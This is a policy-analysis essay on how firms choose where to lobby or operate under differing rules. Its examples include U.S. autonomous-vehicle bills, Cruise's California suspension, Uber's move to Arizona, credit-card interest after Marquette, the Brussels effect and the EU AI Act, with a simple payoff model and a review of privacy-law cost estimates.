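In July 2025 Representative Vince Fong introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act, which would create a federal framework for driverless trucks. Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell followed in early 2026 with a draft of a new SELF DRIVE Act, which covers driverless vehicles more generally. The law firm Sidley writes in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* that the SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of such vehicles.

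The new SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390, relies on a "safety case," a manufacturer's documented argument that its system is safe enough. States could not block the manufacture or sale of a vehicle if its maker had the required safety case, according to a summary on the website PolicyRisk. They would also lose some of their power to demand crash data, but they would keep their authority over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance. A state that requires a human in every taxi might therefore be able to keep that rule if courts treated it as a traffic law rather than as a way of blocking the vehicle.

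The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supported the January draft partly because it would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a trade group representing Waymo and other companies also pushed for the bill, while unions resisted it. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety on the package of bills that included the draft, called some of the proposals "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local consumer laws.

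On February 10, 2026, a House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 by 12 votes to 11. All the subcommittee's Democrats opposed it, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The vote is the latest action listed on wtfvote.us' tracking page for the bill, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

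Driverless trucks have done better in Congress. In May 2026 the House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill. It includes the first federal framework for driverless commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Fong wrote those provisions, which would override state laws requiring a human driver in highly automated trucks, according to the Office of Congressman Fong. His office says that 35 states allow some testing or use of such trucks while others restrict them.

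The industry has a stronger argument for a single rule for trucks than for taxis, because a truck driving from Texas to California has to comply with the law of every state it crosses, while a taxi in Phoenix seldom leaves Arizona. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states have continued to write their own truck rules amid public wariness and some litigation.

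Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, reports that transportation reformers want the new majority to drop the BUILD America 250 Act. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chairman, has said he won't start from scratch because there isn't time. Only one member of each party voted against the bill in committee, so the truck provisions may well return in 2027. The wider bill on driverless vehicles will be harder to pass, since no Democrat voted for it in subcommittee.

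### Places where neither level would help

In Massachusetts, Waymo met opposition at the city and state levels. Members of Boston's city council proposed an ordinance in 2025 that would have required a study of driverless cars and a human safety operator in each one. Governor Maura Healey's administration planned to include a provision legalizing driverless ride services statewide in her economic development bill, but dropped it in the spring of 2026 after labor leaders objected, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), an article based on Boston Globe reporting. One of the unions involved, the App Drivers Union, represents more than 70,000 ride-hailing drivers in the state.

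Yue and Wang suggest that companies have an advantage at the state level because opponents of a new technology tend to be scattered and organize locally. But in Massachusetts, the drivers had a statewide union, and they kept up the pressure locally too. *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes unions and other groups in the Boston area testifying in October 2026 about the risks to safety and jobs.

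New York City was in one respect more accommodating than New York State. In August 2025 the city gave Waymo a permit to test up to eight cars with a trained person behind the wheel. State law blocked a driverless service, and only the state government could change it. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited commercial services outside New York City, but she withdrew the proposal the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. A firm concerned only with winning somewhere would have welcomed her proposal, even though it excluded by far the state's largest market.

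Washington, D.C., has no state government above it. Waymo announced that it would begin carrying passengers there in 2026 and asked residents to press city officials to make the necessary change in the law. On November 12, a committee of the District's council voted down a bill that would have allowed driverless taxis, according to *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026).

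Companies may also find that a city's council and mayor disagree. In October 2026 the Minneapolis city council passed an ordinance on driverless ride services, and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, 2026). The ordinance would have required human monitors in the cars (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday*, 2026). The council then tried to override the veto, while neighboring St. Paul authorized a study of driverless vehicles (Pofahl, *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*, 2026). When Uber and Lyft fought the Minneapolis council over drivers' pay in 2024, they got relief from the state legislature.

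Cities also choose where to lobby, much as a company might. San Francisco can't issue or revoke driverless-car permits, so in July 2026 its leaders turned to Congress. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that they supported a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin to set national standards for how the cars respond to emergency crews. Traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage had increased public scrutiny of the cars, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026). The city wanted national rules from Congress while seeking more local power from the state.

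### Where the companies differ

Waymo, Tesla and the trade association all want wider permission to operate, but they need different things from each government. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet existing vehicle standards. Its main obstacles are state and local laws that require a human driver, which is why it has put so much effort into places like Boston and Washington, D.C.

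Tesla has more at stake in the federal vehicle standards because it designed its Cybercab without a steering wheel or pedals. In October 2024, its chief executive, Elon Musk, complained about having to seek approval state by state and called for a federal process. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that a separate House draft would raise the limit on exempt vehicles from 2,500 a year to 90,000, and that Tesla and Waymo executives both urged the Senate to speed up deployment. The higher limit would matter much more to Tesla than to Waymo's present fleet.

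Tesla has nevertheless been reluctant to use the existing federal exemption process. Amazon's driverless-car company, Zoox, applied for an exemption for its unusual vehicle and received it in the summer of 2026. According to Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to Musk, Tesla put Cybercabs on the road in Austin without going through that process, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Tesla evidently wanted a more favorable federal rule when it called for federal authority.

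Companies have also disagreed about who should be allowed to compete. General Motors, for example, backed state bills that would have allowed only car makers to run driverless ride services. A trade association can ask Congress for a single rule more easily than its members can agree on what that rule should say.

### Cruise and the danger of a single regulator

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had complained that the cars were getting in the way of its crews, but the companies won because the decision belonged to the state.

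On the night of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, after a dispute about the crash, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, ending the company's driverless service throughout California. The department said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

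If cities had issued the permits, San Francisco might have suspended the service while Los Angeles or San Diego waited for more information. Cruise would have kept permission to operate in part of the state, and it could have tried to rebuild trust in a city where people were less angry. Because a single regulator issued the permits, Cruise lost access to all of California when that one relationship went bad. A firm confident of the state's support today may therefore still have reason to want cities to keep some power.

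But local control would probably have helped Cruise less than this suggests. San Francisco was by far its most important market in California, and the city would likely have restricted it sooner than the state did. Other cities would also have heard that the company had misled regulators. Texas and Arizona did not suspend Cruise, but the company stopped its driverless operations everywhere two days after California's decision to regain public trust. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, which the same California agencies regulated, kept its permits and continued to grow.

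### What would count against the view

Venue choice fits the driverless-car industry's shifting positions well. Companies defended California's authority against San Francisco, but also asked Congress to limit the authority of states like California. They lobbied a city directly when it had the power to decide, as Waymo did in Washington, D.C. Neither early permission nor an advantage over rivals explains all three positions.

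The view is hard to test because it can explain almost any choice of venue. Whether a company lobbies a state or Congress, one can say that it chose the place where it had the best chance. To test the view, a researcher has to measure how friendly each venue is before the company chooses, using evidence such as past votes, party control and the strength of unions. Yue and Wang came close to this when they compared the politics of states with those of the places that had banned drones.

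If a firm kept lobbying a venue that refused it, despite having better options elsewhere, that would count against the view. The driverless-car industry has asked Congress for preemption on and off since 2017 without getting it, while many states have said yes. Its lobbyists may think the chance of success is small but the prize is large, and they need the federal government to change the vehicle standards. Still, their persistence looks more like a lasting wish for one national rule than a search for the easiest win.

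Evidence against the view would also include a firm supporting a stricter rule at a higher level when it already had a lenient one below. Uber and Lyft did something like this in 2022, when they supported Washington State's pay standards for drivers, which also covered places that previously had none. A firm that cared only about the friendliest venue would have fought Seattle's rules without supporting standards for the rest of the state.

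The new Congress may offer a better test. If the driverless-car industry lobbies wherever it is strongest, it should put less effort into a Democratic House and more into federal agencies and friendly states. If it mainly wants a single national rule, it should keep lobbying Congress and offer concessions on safety data or jobs. The District of Columbia could provide an even clearer test, because Congress can override the District's laws without changing any state's. If Waymo asked Congress to do this, the override would help it in only one city and would not create a national rule, so the choice of a favorable venue would explain the request much better than a preference for a single rule.

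## Whether firms really move to laxer places

A patchwork of differing rules is mostly a disadvantage for a firm that has to operate everywhere, but a firm that can choose where to work can also choose which rules apply to it. Such a firm might defend a patchwork even if it had no rivals to burden and no legislators to reassure, because a single national rule could take away the laxest option. How much this matters depends on how often firms really move.

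Jurisdictional arbitrage means placing an activity where the rules are laxest to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, distinguishes it from categorical arbitrage, in which a firm stays where it is but presents its activity as something that lighter rules cover. Uber did this when it classified its drivers as independent contractors. Venue choice differs from both because it aims to change the rules. A company that asks the Texas legislature to overrule Austin is trying to change the rules in Austin, which it would not do by moving to Dallas.

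### Rules that follow the work and rules that follow the customer

A firm can escape a rule by moving only if the rule depends on where the firm does its work, as limits on factory smoke and permits for testing cars on a state's roads do. Other rules depend on where the customer is. A safety standard for every toy sold in a country covers toys made anywhere, so a toy maker can escape it only by no longer selling in that country.

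A driverless-car company can test in Arizona instead of California and use most of what its engineers learn in either state. But it has much less choice about where to operate once it starts selling rides, because it can't carry passengers around San Francisco from Phoenix.

Facebook's response to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, shows how far a company can avoid a law that uses both tests. Facebook had managed the data of users in much of the world from its Irish office, where it paid low corporate taxes. Before the law took effect in 2018, Pollman writes, the company changed its terms so that its American headquarters, which was subject to weaker privacy law, would handle the data of 1.5 billion of those users, all outside Europe. It could not do this for its European users, because the law protected them wherever the company kept its offices.

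### Uber's move to Arizona

The best-known case of a technology firm moving to escape a rule began in San Francisco in December 2016, when Uber started testing self-driving Volvos without the permit that California required. The permit cost $150, and Google, Tesla, Ford and BMW already had one, according to Digital Trends. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person," and Uber first argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because someone was always monitoring them.

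The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of all 16 cars after about a week of testing. The next morning Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona treated self-driving cars like any others, and its governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads."

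The move was quick and cheap, but less than three months later, in March 2017, Uber accepted a California permit for two cars, Fortune (2017) reported. It evidently wanted to test in San Francisco enough to follow the rules it had refused.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator behind the wheel had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down toward the center console. Uber had planned to put two people in the front of each car in San Francisco, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). Uber cut the number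 to one in the fall of 2017.

Uber had submitted no safety plan or application to Arizona because the state required neither. California's permit required specialized training for operators, but it is hard to say whether the permit would have prevented the crash. Uber was testing in San Francisco again by the time of the crash, presumably with the same software and staffing.

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. A week later, Ducey suspended its tests in Arizona but left the rules unchanged for other companies. Less than three weeks before the crash, he had issued an order that, according to law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in effect allowed commercial driverless taxis (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2018). In late 2019, the NTSB criticized Arizona for still letting other companies test exactly as Uber had.

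Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, reacted differently. In July 2018 its transportation department published testing guidance that covered operator training, fatigue and inattention, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the guidance. The state's permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there, including Uber, applied for it. The department thought they valued the permit as a stamp of approval. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it chose a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh instead of returning to Arizona.

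Arizona no longer seems to be among the laxest states. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) sorts states into three groups by how strict they were as of January 2026. It uses Arizona to illustrate the middle group, in which officials review documents such as safety plans and can restrict or suspend a service.

### Where driverless companies test

State legislators often believe they are competing for driverless-car companies, according to The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* (2021). It is less clear whether lax rules attract those companies. In 2015, the Texas A&M Transportation Institute found too little data to tell whether state laws affected the industry's development, and no study published since then seems to have isolated their effect.

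California's mileage counts come closest to the needed data. *The state of self-driving car laws across the U.S* (Brookings, 2018) noted that growth in California's test miles had slowed after September 2016, as other states were passing laws to attract testing. A slowdown would be expected if companies were leaving for laxer states, but it didn't last. *Autonomous Vehicles Permit Holders Report More Than 2 Million Test Miles* (CollisionWeek, 2019) reported that the state's next count of miles tested with a safety driver rose to more than 2 million, from about 500,000 the year before. California required permits in both years.

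Later counts have varied just as widely. They fell from over 9 million miles to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and were back above 9 million a year later (California DMV, 2026). Cruise's shutdown in late 2023 probably explains part of the fall. The figures also cover only cars with testing permits, so a company's miles can drop out of the count when it begins commercial service. Arizona has no comparable series because it did not require companies testing with a person in the car to report anything.

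Comparisons between states suggest that companies avoid very strict rules but don't necessarily look for the laxest. New York allowed testing of self-driving cars only under direct State Police supervision, and companies did little of it there despite the size of the market, according to Mondaq's *The States Look At Autonomous Vehicles*. But Florida, which had few rules, and California, which had many, both attracted testing. The start-up Drive.ai chose Texas as a middle ground between California and Arizona, according to Axios' *States are sewing a patchwork of AV regulations*.

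Companies also value explicit legal permission. Nuro, a California company that makes driverless delivery vehicles, started its service in Houston partly because Texas had few regulatory hurdles. Its head of state and local policy, Katie Stevens, told Governing that Texas also offered "explicit authorization" and a path to commercial service that some states lacked. In a state with no law on driverless cars, a company risks an official later deciding that its cars were illegal all along, even though the state may look lax.

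The clearest departures were by autonomous truck companies. Jalopnik's *Autonomous Truck Companies Are Leaving California For Texas* reports that Kodiak, Aurora and Gatik, all with roots in California, took their truck testing to Texas, which had passed a law allowing it in 2017. California had not yet written rules for driverless trucks, so the companies could not legally test there, which is a much stronger reason to move than having to get a $150 permit.

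Firms that want to run driverless vehicles now have many states to choose from. By April 2026, 26 states allowed fully driverless vehicles on public roads, according to MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026).

### Credit cards after the Marquette decision

Banking is a much larger example. Thirty-seven states capped credit card interest before 1978, most of them below 18 percent, according to Demos, a think tank critical of the card industry. Each cap covered loans to that state's residents, so a bank that lent in many states had to obey many caps.

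*Marquette* concerned a Nebraska bank that issued credit cards to people in Minnesota. The U.S. Supreme Court (1978) held that federal banking law let a national bank charge the interest rate its home state allowed, so the limit now depended on the bank's state instead of the customer's. The Court accepted that this "may impair the ability of States to maintain effective usury laws," meaning laws against excessive interest, and left any correction to Congress.

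The decision came as interest rates were rising steeply. Banks were paying about 19 percent to borrow, according to NerdWallet's *Why So Many Credit Cards Are From Delaware*, and New York's cap on interest rates kept them from charging enough to cover it. South Dakota lifted its own limits, and Citicorp, the New York company that owned Citibank, opened a bank in Sioux Falls to run its national card business.

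Seven years later, that bank was the largest in South Dakota. According to the Chicago Fed, it had 3,462 employees and $12.0 billion in domestic assets, of which $11.6 billion were loans to individuals. That is more than $3 million in loans per employee, so Citicorp had moved a lot of business with relatively few people. Banking companies from Texas and Nebraska also opened subsidiaries in South Dakota, and other card issuers chose Delaware.

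Hall (2024) writes that limits on interest rates "effectively ended nationwide." Hall used the decision as a natural experiment, since it changed more in states that had regulated this kind of credit strictly. Hall examined what happened to shops once bank cards replaced their own store credit, and estimated that a 20 percent fall in lending by merchants raised the net number of new businesses by about 4 percent. The study doesn't measure how many banks moved, but it indicates that one ruling on whose law applies changed retail trade across the country.

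Arbitrage was so complete here because loans cost nothing to transport, one move gave a bank access to every customer in the country, and federal law prevented the customers' states from applying their own rules. Ride-hailing and delivery robots meet none of these conditions, because the firm has to be physically present on the customer's street. Software is as easy to supply from a distance as credit, so how much an AI developer could gain by moving depends largely on whether its users' states can apply their laws to it.

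### Factories and pollution rules

Economists have studied relocation most thoroughly in heavy industry. The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that strict environmental rules drive dirty production to countries with lax ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says such relocation is most likely where transport costs are low and firms can easily move their capital.

Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) reviewed the evidence in *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* and found that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity and affect where firms put their plants, at least in the short run and mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. But these effects were small compared with general trends in production. The rules also led firms to invent cleaner technologies, though not enough to cover the cost of complying.

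An OECD paper, *Do environmental policies affect global value chains* (2016), studied manufacturing in selected rich and emerging economies during the 1990s and 2000s. It used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether environmental policy also affects trade. Stricter policy had no significant effect on a country's total trade in manufactured goods. It put the country at a disadvantage in dirty industries and gave it an advantage in cleaner ones, but these effects were much smaller than those of removing trade barriers.

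The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to technology firms. A steelworks stays where it is partly because moving it would be very expensive, while Uber moved its test fleet overnight. But some of the other reasons for staying also apply to technology firms. Pollman asks why companies don't engage in more arbitrage, given how much laws differ around the world, and part of her answer is that laws come in bundles. A company that moves to Arizona for its rules on test cars also has to accept the state's other laws, and it has to consider where its engineers want to live and where its investors are. Nuro could start its service in Houston and keep its headquarters in Mountain View, California, because it had to move only the vehicles.

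Pollman's other explanation is that the public may turn against a company that avoids rules too openly. When London refused to renew Uber's license in 2017, the city's transport authority cited software that the company had used to evade officials in other places. Uber got a shorter license the next year, after promising changes. A company that exploits lax enforcement in one city may therefore face penalties in another where it has more customers.

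### Large markets with strict rules

The political scientist David Vogel argued in *Trading Up* (1995) that governments often adopt stricter rules rather than compete to attract firms with lax ones. His main example was car emissions. California was too large a market to give up, so car makers built cars that met its strict limits, and other governments then found it easier to adopt similar limits. Vogel called this the California effect. He also noticed that German car makers, which already met American standards, supported stricter ones in Europe. Unlike some of their European competitors, they had already paid for the technology.

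Anu Bradford, a law professor, later described a similar Brussels effect, in which companies around the world follow EU rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* distinguishes two forms. In the de facto form, companies adopt the EU standard for all their products because they have to meet it in Europe anyway. In the de jure form, other governments copy the EU's law.

Bradford set several conditions for the effect. The market has to be large, and its government has to be willing and able to enforce strict rules. The rules have to target something that can't move elsewhere, such as consumers rather than capital. Making one product for everyone also has to be cheaper than making a separate version for each market. A car maker might find it too expensive to design two engines, but a software company can often change a setting for European users, as Facebook in effect did with its terms.

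The EU's AI Act is a recent test. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analyzed the disclosures of 2,973 companies and found that 47 percent of those that mentioned the act had their headquarters outside the EU, according to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026). The foundation saw this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though one that "is not yet broad-based." The figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it doesn't measure what proportion of foreign companies mentioned the act, and a company can mention a law in its annual report without following it outside Europe.

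Some American technology firms have responded to EU digital rules by changing only their European services, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. Lawmakers in a large market may also soften its rules under pressure. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes American tariff threats and lobbying by companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. In May 2026, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to weaken and delay parts of the EU AI Act, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*. The companies stayed in the European market and got milder rules there by lobbying.

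Where the California effect is strong, a firm that can move gains less from a patchwork of local rules. If it builds everything to the strictest large market's standard, lax rules elsewhere save it nothing. Like the German car makers, it may even want the laxer places to adopt the strict standard.

### Threats to leave

Companies threaten to leave more often than they go, and the threats are least credible when a rule applies to any company serving local customers, wherever it is based. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Uber and Lyft did leave Austin, but they returned after the state overruled the city.

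*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has also warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development to places with minimal oversight. This threat is more plausible because it concerns where developers work rather than where they sell. But the paper disputes that the lax destinations are as attractive as companies suggest, and calls the supposed "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. There does not seem to be a study of where AI firms have moved after a new law, as there is for factories, so the warning remains a prediction by a company with an interest in lighter rules.

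Governments can also respond to companies that leave. *AI regulation* (2025), an article on how governments and companies compete over AI rules, models this in three steps. A government decides whether to regulate, companies either adapt or try to avoid the rules through arbitrage, and the government then either tolerates the evasion or extends its rules across borders. A company that moves its work may therefore still be covered if the government later extends the law to anyone who sells to the state's residents.

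### Whether companies that can move defend the patchwork

Regulatory arbitrage transformed consumer lending but has had little effect on manufacturing. It has influenced where driverless-car companies test and first offer their services, and it explains several departures from California. It hardly exists for services that a firm has to provide where the customer lives.

Even the firms that moved have not generally defended the patchwork of state rules. Uber, which made the most famous use of the differences between states, also joined the 2017 push for Congress to preempt state rules on how driverless cars perform. Arizona gave Uber a place to test, but the company hoped to sell rides in every large city. The truck developers are in a similar position, because a company that tests in Texas will still want to deliver goods in California.

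The card-issuing banks had more reason to want states to keep different rules, because a national cap on interest rates would have taken away what they had gained by moving to South Dakota and Delaware, where the rules were laxer. But their position fell well short of support for local control, because they also depended on federal law to stop states with stricter caps, such as Minnesota, from enforcing them.

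Young firms are the most likely to value a patchwork for the choice it offers, as the Kauffman Foundation argued. They can benefit without moving, by opening first where officials are friendly. A company can easily run sixteen test cars in one welcoming state, but the choice becomes less valuable as the company runs out of friendly places and has to seek permission elsewhere.

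## When a patchwork pays: a worked comparison

Under a patchwork of local rules, a firm can start wherever it is welcome, but it must pay to comply with each set of rules, and some places may shut it out. A single preemption law would open every place at once, if the legislature passed it. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate when each option is worth more.

Asking for one law pays, on average,

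q × [k(v − b) − F]

Here q is the chance that the legislature passes a law the firm can accept, and k is the number of places the firm could then serve. Each place is worth v to the firm, minus b, the burden of rules there, such as a background check that puts off drivers. F is the cost of complying with the law, which is the same however many places the firm serves. If no acceptable law passes, the firm earns nothing.

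Working under local rules pays

m(v − b + r) − d × f

Here m is the number of places that admit the firm, and r is the extra profit it makes in each because local rules keep rivals out. The firm must comply with d distinct sets of rules, at a cost of f each. Twenty cities with the same ordinance add 20 to m but only 1 to d.

### A start-up and a large firm

Let v = 10, b = 2, F = 20 and f = 3, and suppose at first that local rules exclude no rivals, so r = 0. F is higher than f because we assume that a state or national law requires more of a firm than a city ordinance does.

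A start-up that serves five places, each with its own rules, earns 5 × 8 − 5 × 3 = 25. Under a single law it would earn 5 × 8 − 20 = 20, so it would prefer the separate rules even if the single law were certain to pass. The right to enter 45 other places is worth nothing to a firm that can't yet reach them. This result depends on the single law's high fixed cost. If the law cost only 3 to comply with, the start-up would earn 37 under it and would prefer to ask for it whenever q was above about 0.68.

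A large firm could serve 50 places, but only 20 allow it to operate. It earns 20 × 8 − 20 × 3 = 100 under local rules and would earn 50 × 8 − 20 = 380 under one law. It therefore prefers local rules only if the law's chance of passing is below 100/380, or about 0.26. The table also shows what happens if the 20 places share three sets of rules, or if local rules keep out rivals and so add 4 to the firm's profit in each place.

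| Firm | Local rules pay | One law pays, if passed | Firm prefers local rules if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in 5 places, 5 rule sets | 25 | 20 | Any value |
| Large firm in 20 places, 20 rule sets | 100 | 380 | 0.26 |
| Large firm in 20 places, 3 rule sets | 151 | 380 | 0.40 |
| Large firm in 20 places, 20 rule sets, rivals excluded | 180 | 380 | 0.47 |

The large firm would gain 280 by moving from 20 sets of local rules to one law. It would gain 240 of that by entering the 30 places that had kept it out, and only 40 from cheaper compliance. With these numbers, a firm that complains about a patchwork has much more to gain from overriding bans than from lowering compliance costs.

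### What the model leaves out

In the model, a firm whose request fails earns nothing. This is realistic for a delivery-robot company whose robots can't legally use sidewalks without a new law, but not for Uber or Waymo, which could keep operating under existing rules while they asked for better ones. If the large firm still earns 100 after a failed attempt, asking for one law is worthwhile whenever the campaign costs less than 280q. Even a 10 percent chance of success would justify spending up to 28. This may be why the driverless-car industry has returned to Congress so often since 2017.

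A firm with an existing business has more to fear from a bad law than from no law. Suppose it earns 100 now and would earn 380 under the law it wants. If it asks for that law, it has a 10 percent chance of getting it, a 40 percent chance of getting one so strict that it has to close, and a 50 percent chance that nothing passes. Its expected earnings are then 38 + 0 + 50 = 88, so it would do better not to ask. The danger is greatest with a federal ceiling, because state and local governments can't correct it and Congress may not return to the subject for decades.

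In the model, every rule also imposes the same burden. If the single law imposed a burden of 5 per place instead of 2, it would be worth 230 to the large firm, and the firm would need a 43 percent chance of getting it instead of 26 percent. But if the law were certain to pass, the firm would gain on balance at any burden below 7.6. A large firm can therefore benefit from a single rule much stricter than the local ones it replaces, which helps explain why Uber and Lyft accepted statewide pay standards in Washington.

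Precedent could make local rules better or worse for a firm. A strict rule it accepts in one city may spread to others, as Uber seems to have feared in Austin, but a successful trial may persuade other cities to let the firm in. The firm can also use what it learns from trials to reduce the burden of later rules.

Complying can improve a firm's reputation too. For *It may be a pain in the backside but*, Buckley, Caulfield and Becker (2021) interviewed 14 executives at six British and Irish companies about the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Some of the companies used compliance to signal that customers could trust them. The executives also reported higher costs and more bureaucracy.

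### The trillion-dollar estimate for state privacy laws

The best-known estimate of what a patchwork costs concerns data privacy, on which Congress has passed no general law. *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* was published in 2022 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that wants Congress to preempt state privacy laws. It estimated that if all 50 states passed their own laws within 15 years, the laws would by then cost the economy $239 billion a year. Businesses would bear $127 billion of this because of their own states' laws and $112 billion because of other states' laws. Over ten years, the cost of out-of-state laws would exceed $1 trillion.

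To get these figures, ITIF counted the privacy restrictions that each state passed between 2003 and 2021 and compared the counts with the profits of each state's industries. It gave more weight to industries that spend heavily on software, and it weighted other states' restrictions by those states' share of the relevant markets. Each additional restriction was associated with a 0.39 percent fall in profits. ITIF then assigned each state 10, 4 or 2 restrictions, depending on how strict it expected the state to be.

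The comparison gave a data-deletion right the same weight as an audit requirement, although ITIF acknowledged that the deletion right costs more. It controlled for year, industry and the size of each state's economy, but not for other lasting differences between states. If states like California differ from the rest in ways that also affect profits, the estimate would partly reflect those differences.

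More importantly, the trillion dollars includes the burden of the rules themselves, b, as well as the cost of having 50 differing laws instead of one, d × f. For example, it includes whatever a Texas company loses by following California's restrictions when it sells to Californians, though the company would lose much the same under a federal law with the same restrictions. In the headline of its press release, *50-State Patchwork of Privacy Laws Could Cost $1 Trillion* (2022), ITIF said the patchwork could cost that much "more than a single federal law," but the study did not estimate the cost of a federal law.

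An earlier study, ITIF (2019), put the cost of a strict federal privacy law at about $122 billion a year. About $104 billion of this came from less access to data and less effective advertising. Those losses depend on what a law forbids, not on how many laws there are. The two studies used different methods, so subtracting one total from the other would not give the cost of the patchwork. But the earlier study suggests that strictness accounts for most of the cost of privacy laws.

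### California's official estimates

ITIF checked its method against an official estimate for the California Consumer Privacy Act, which took effect in 2020. It calculated that the act would cost Californian businesses $46 billion a year, close to what it described as the state's estimate of $55 billion a year. But *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Roland-Holst, Evans and colleagues, 2019), a study for the state's attorney general, gives $55 billion as the total cost of initial compliance, not an annual cost. If firms pay most of that only once, ITIF's estimate is several times too high compared with the state's.

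Even as an estimate of a one-time cost, $55 billion was a "back of the envelope" calculation. Roland-Holst and colleagues took their costs from a survey of companies with at least 500 employees, although nearly 99 percent of California's businesses are smaller. They assumed that a firm with fewer than 20 employees would spend $50,000 and one with more than 500 would spend $2 million, and that the act would cover 75 percent of businesses. They said their figures for smaller firms were an upper bound.

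The CDP Institute's *CCPA Compliance Could Cost $55 Billion* called the $55 billion estimate "probably much too high," because few small businesses hold data on the 50,000 consumers that would bring them under the act. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Comments on the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* argued that the true costs were higher than the state's estimates and far outweighed the benefits.

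California has since added rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. The official estimate put their cost at $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of $1.08 billion a year over ten years, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024). The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) also expected businesses to save an average of almost $19 billion a year through reduced cybercrime. If that were right, the savings would exceed the costs, and b would be negative. CMC (2024), in a critique that the chamber published, argued that the agency had understated the costs, which covered only wages and contractors.

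Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, broke the official figures down by firm. A risk assessment would take 120 hours and cost $6,768 in the first year, and changes to automated decision systems would cost between $21,874 and $32,810. In later years, a firm would pay 15 to 30 percent of the first-year cost. Rinehart thought these estimates were too low, partly because many small firms would have to hire outside consultants. He also asked three AI models to estimate the hours. Two gave 400 to 580 hours for the first year of risk assessment, and the third gave 90 to 250. Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic," and the range is too wide to show much about what firms will spend.

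### What one more state costs a start-up

The most direct evidence on f comes from Engine, a start-up advocacy group that wants a federal privacy law. Engine (2023) told a House subcommittee that individual start-ups had spent between $15,000 and more than $60,000 on each state added to the patchwork, and between $100,000 and more than $300,000 on privacy in total. A typical start-up with its first venture funding has about $55,000 a month to spend, so complying with one more state's law could use up between a week's budget and more than a month's.

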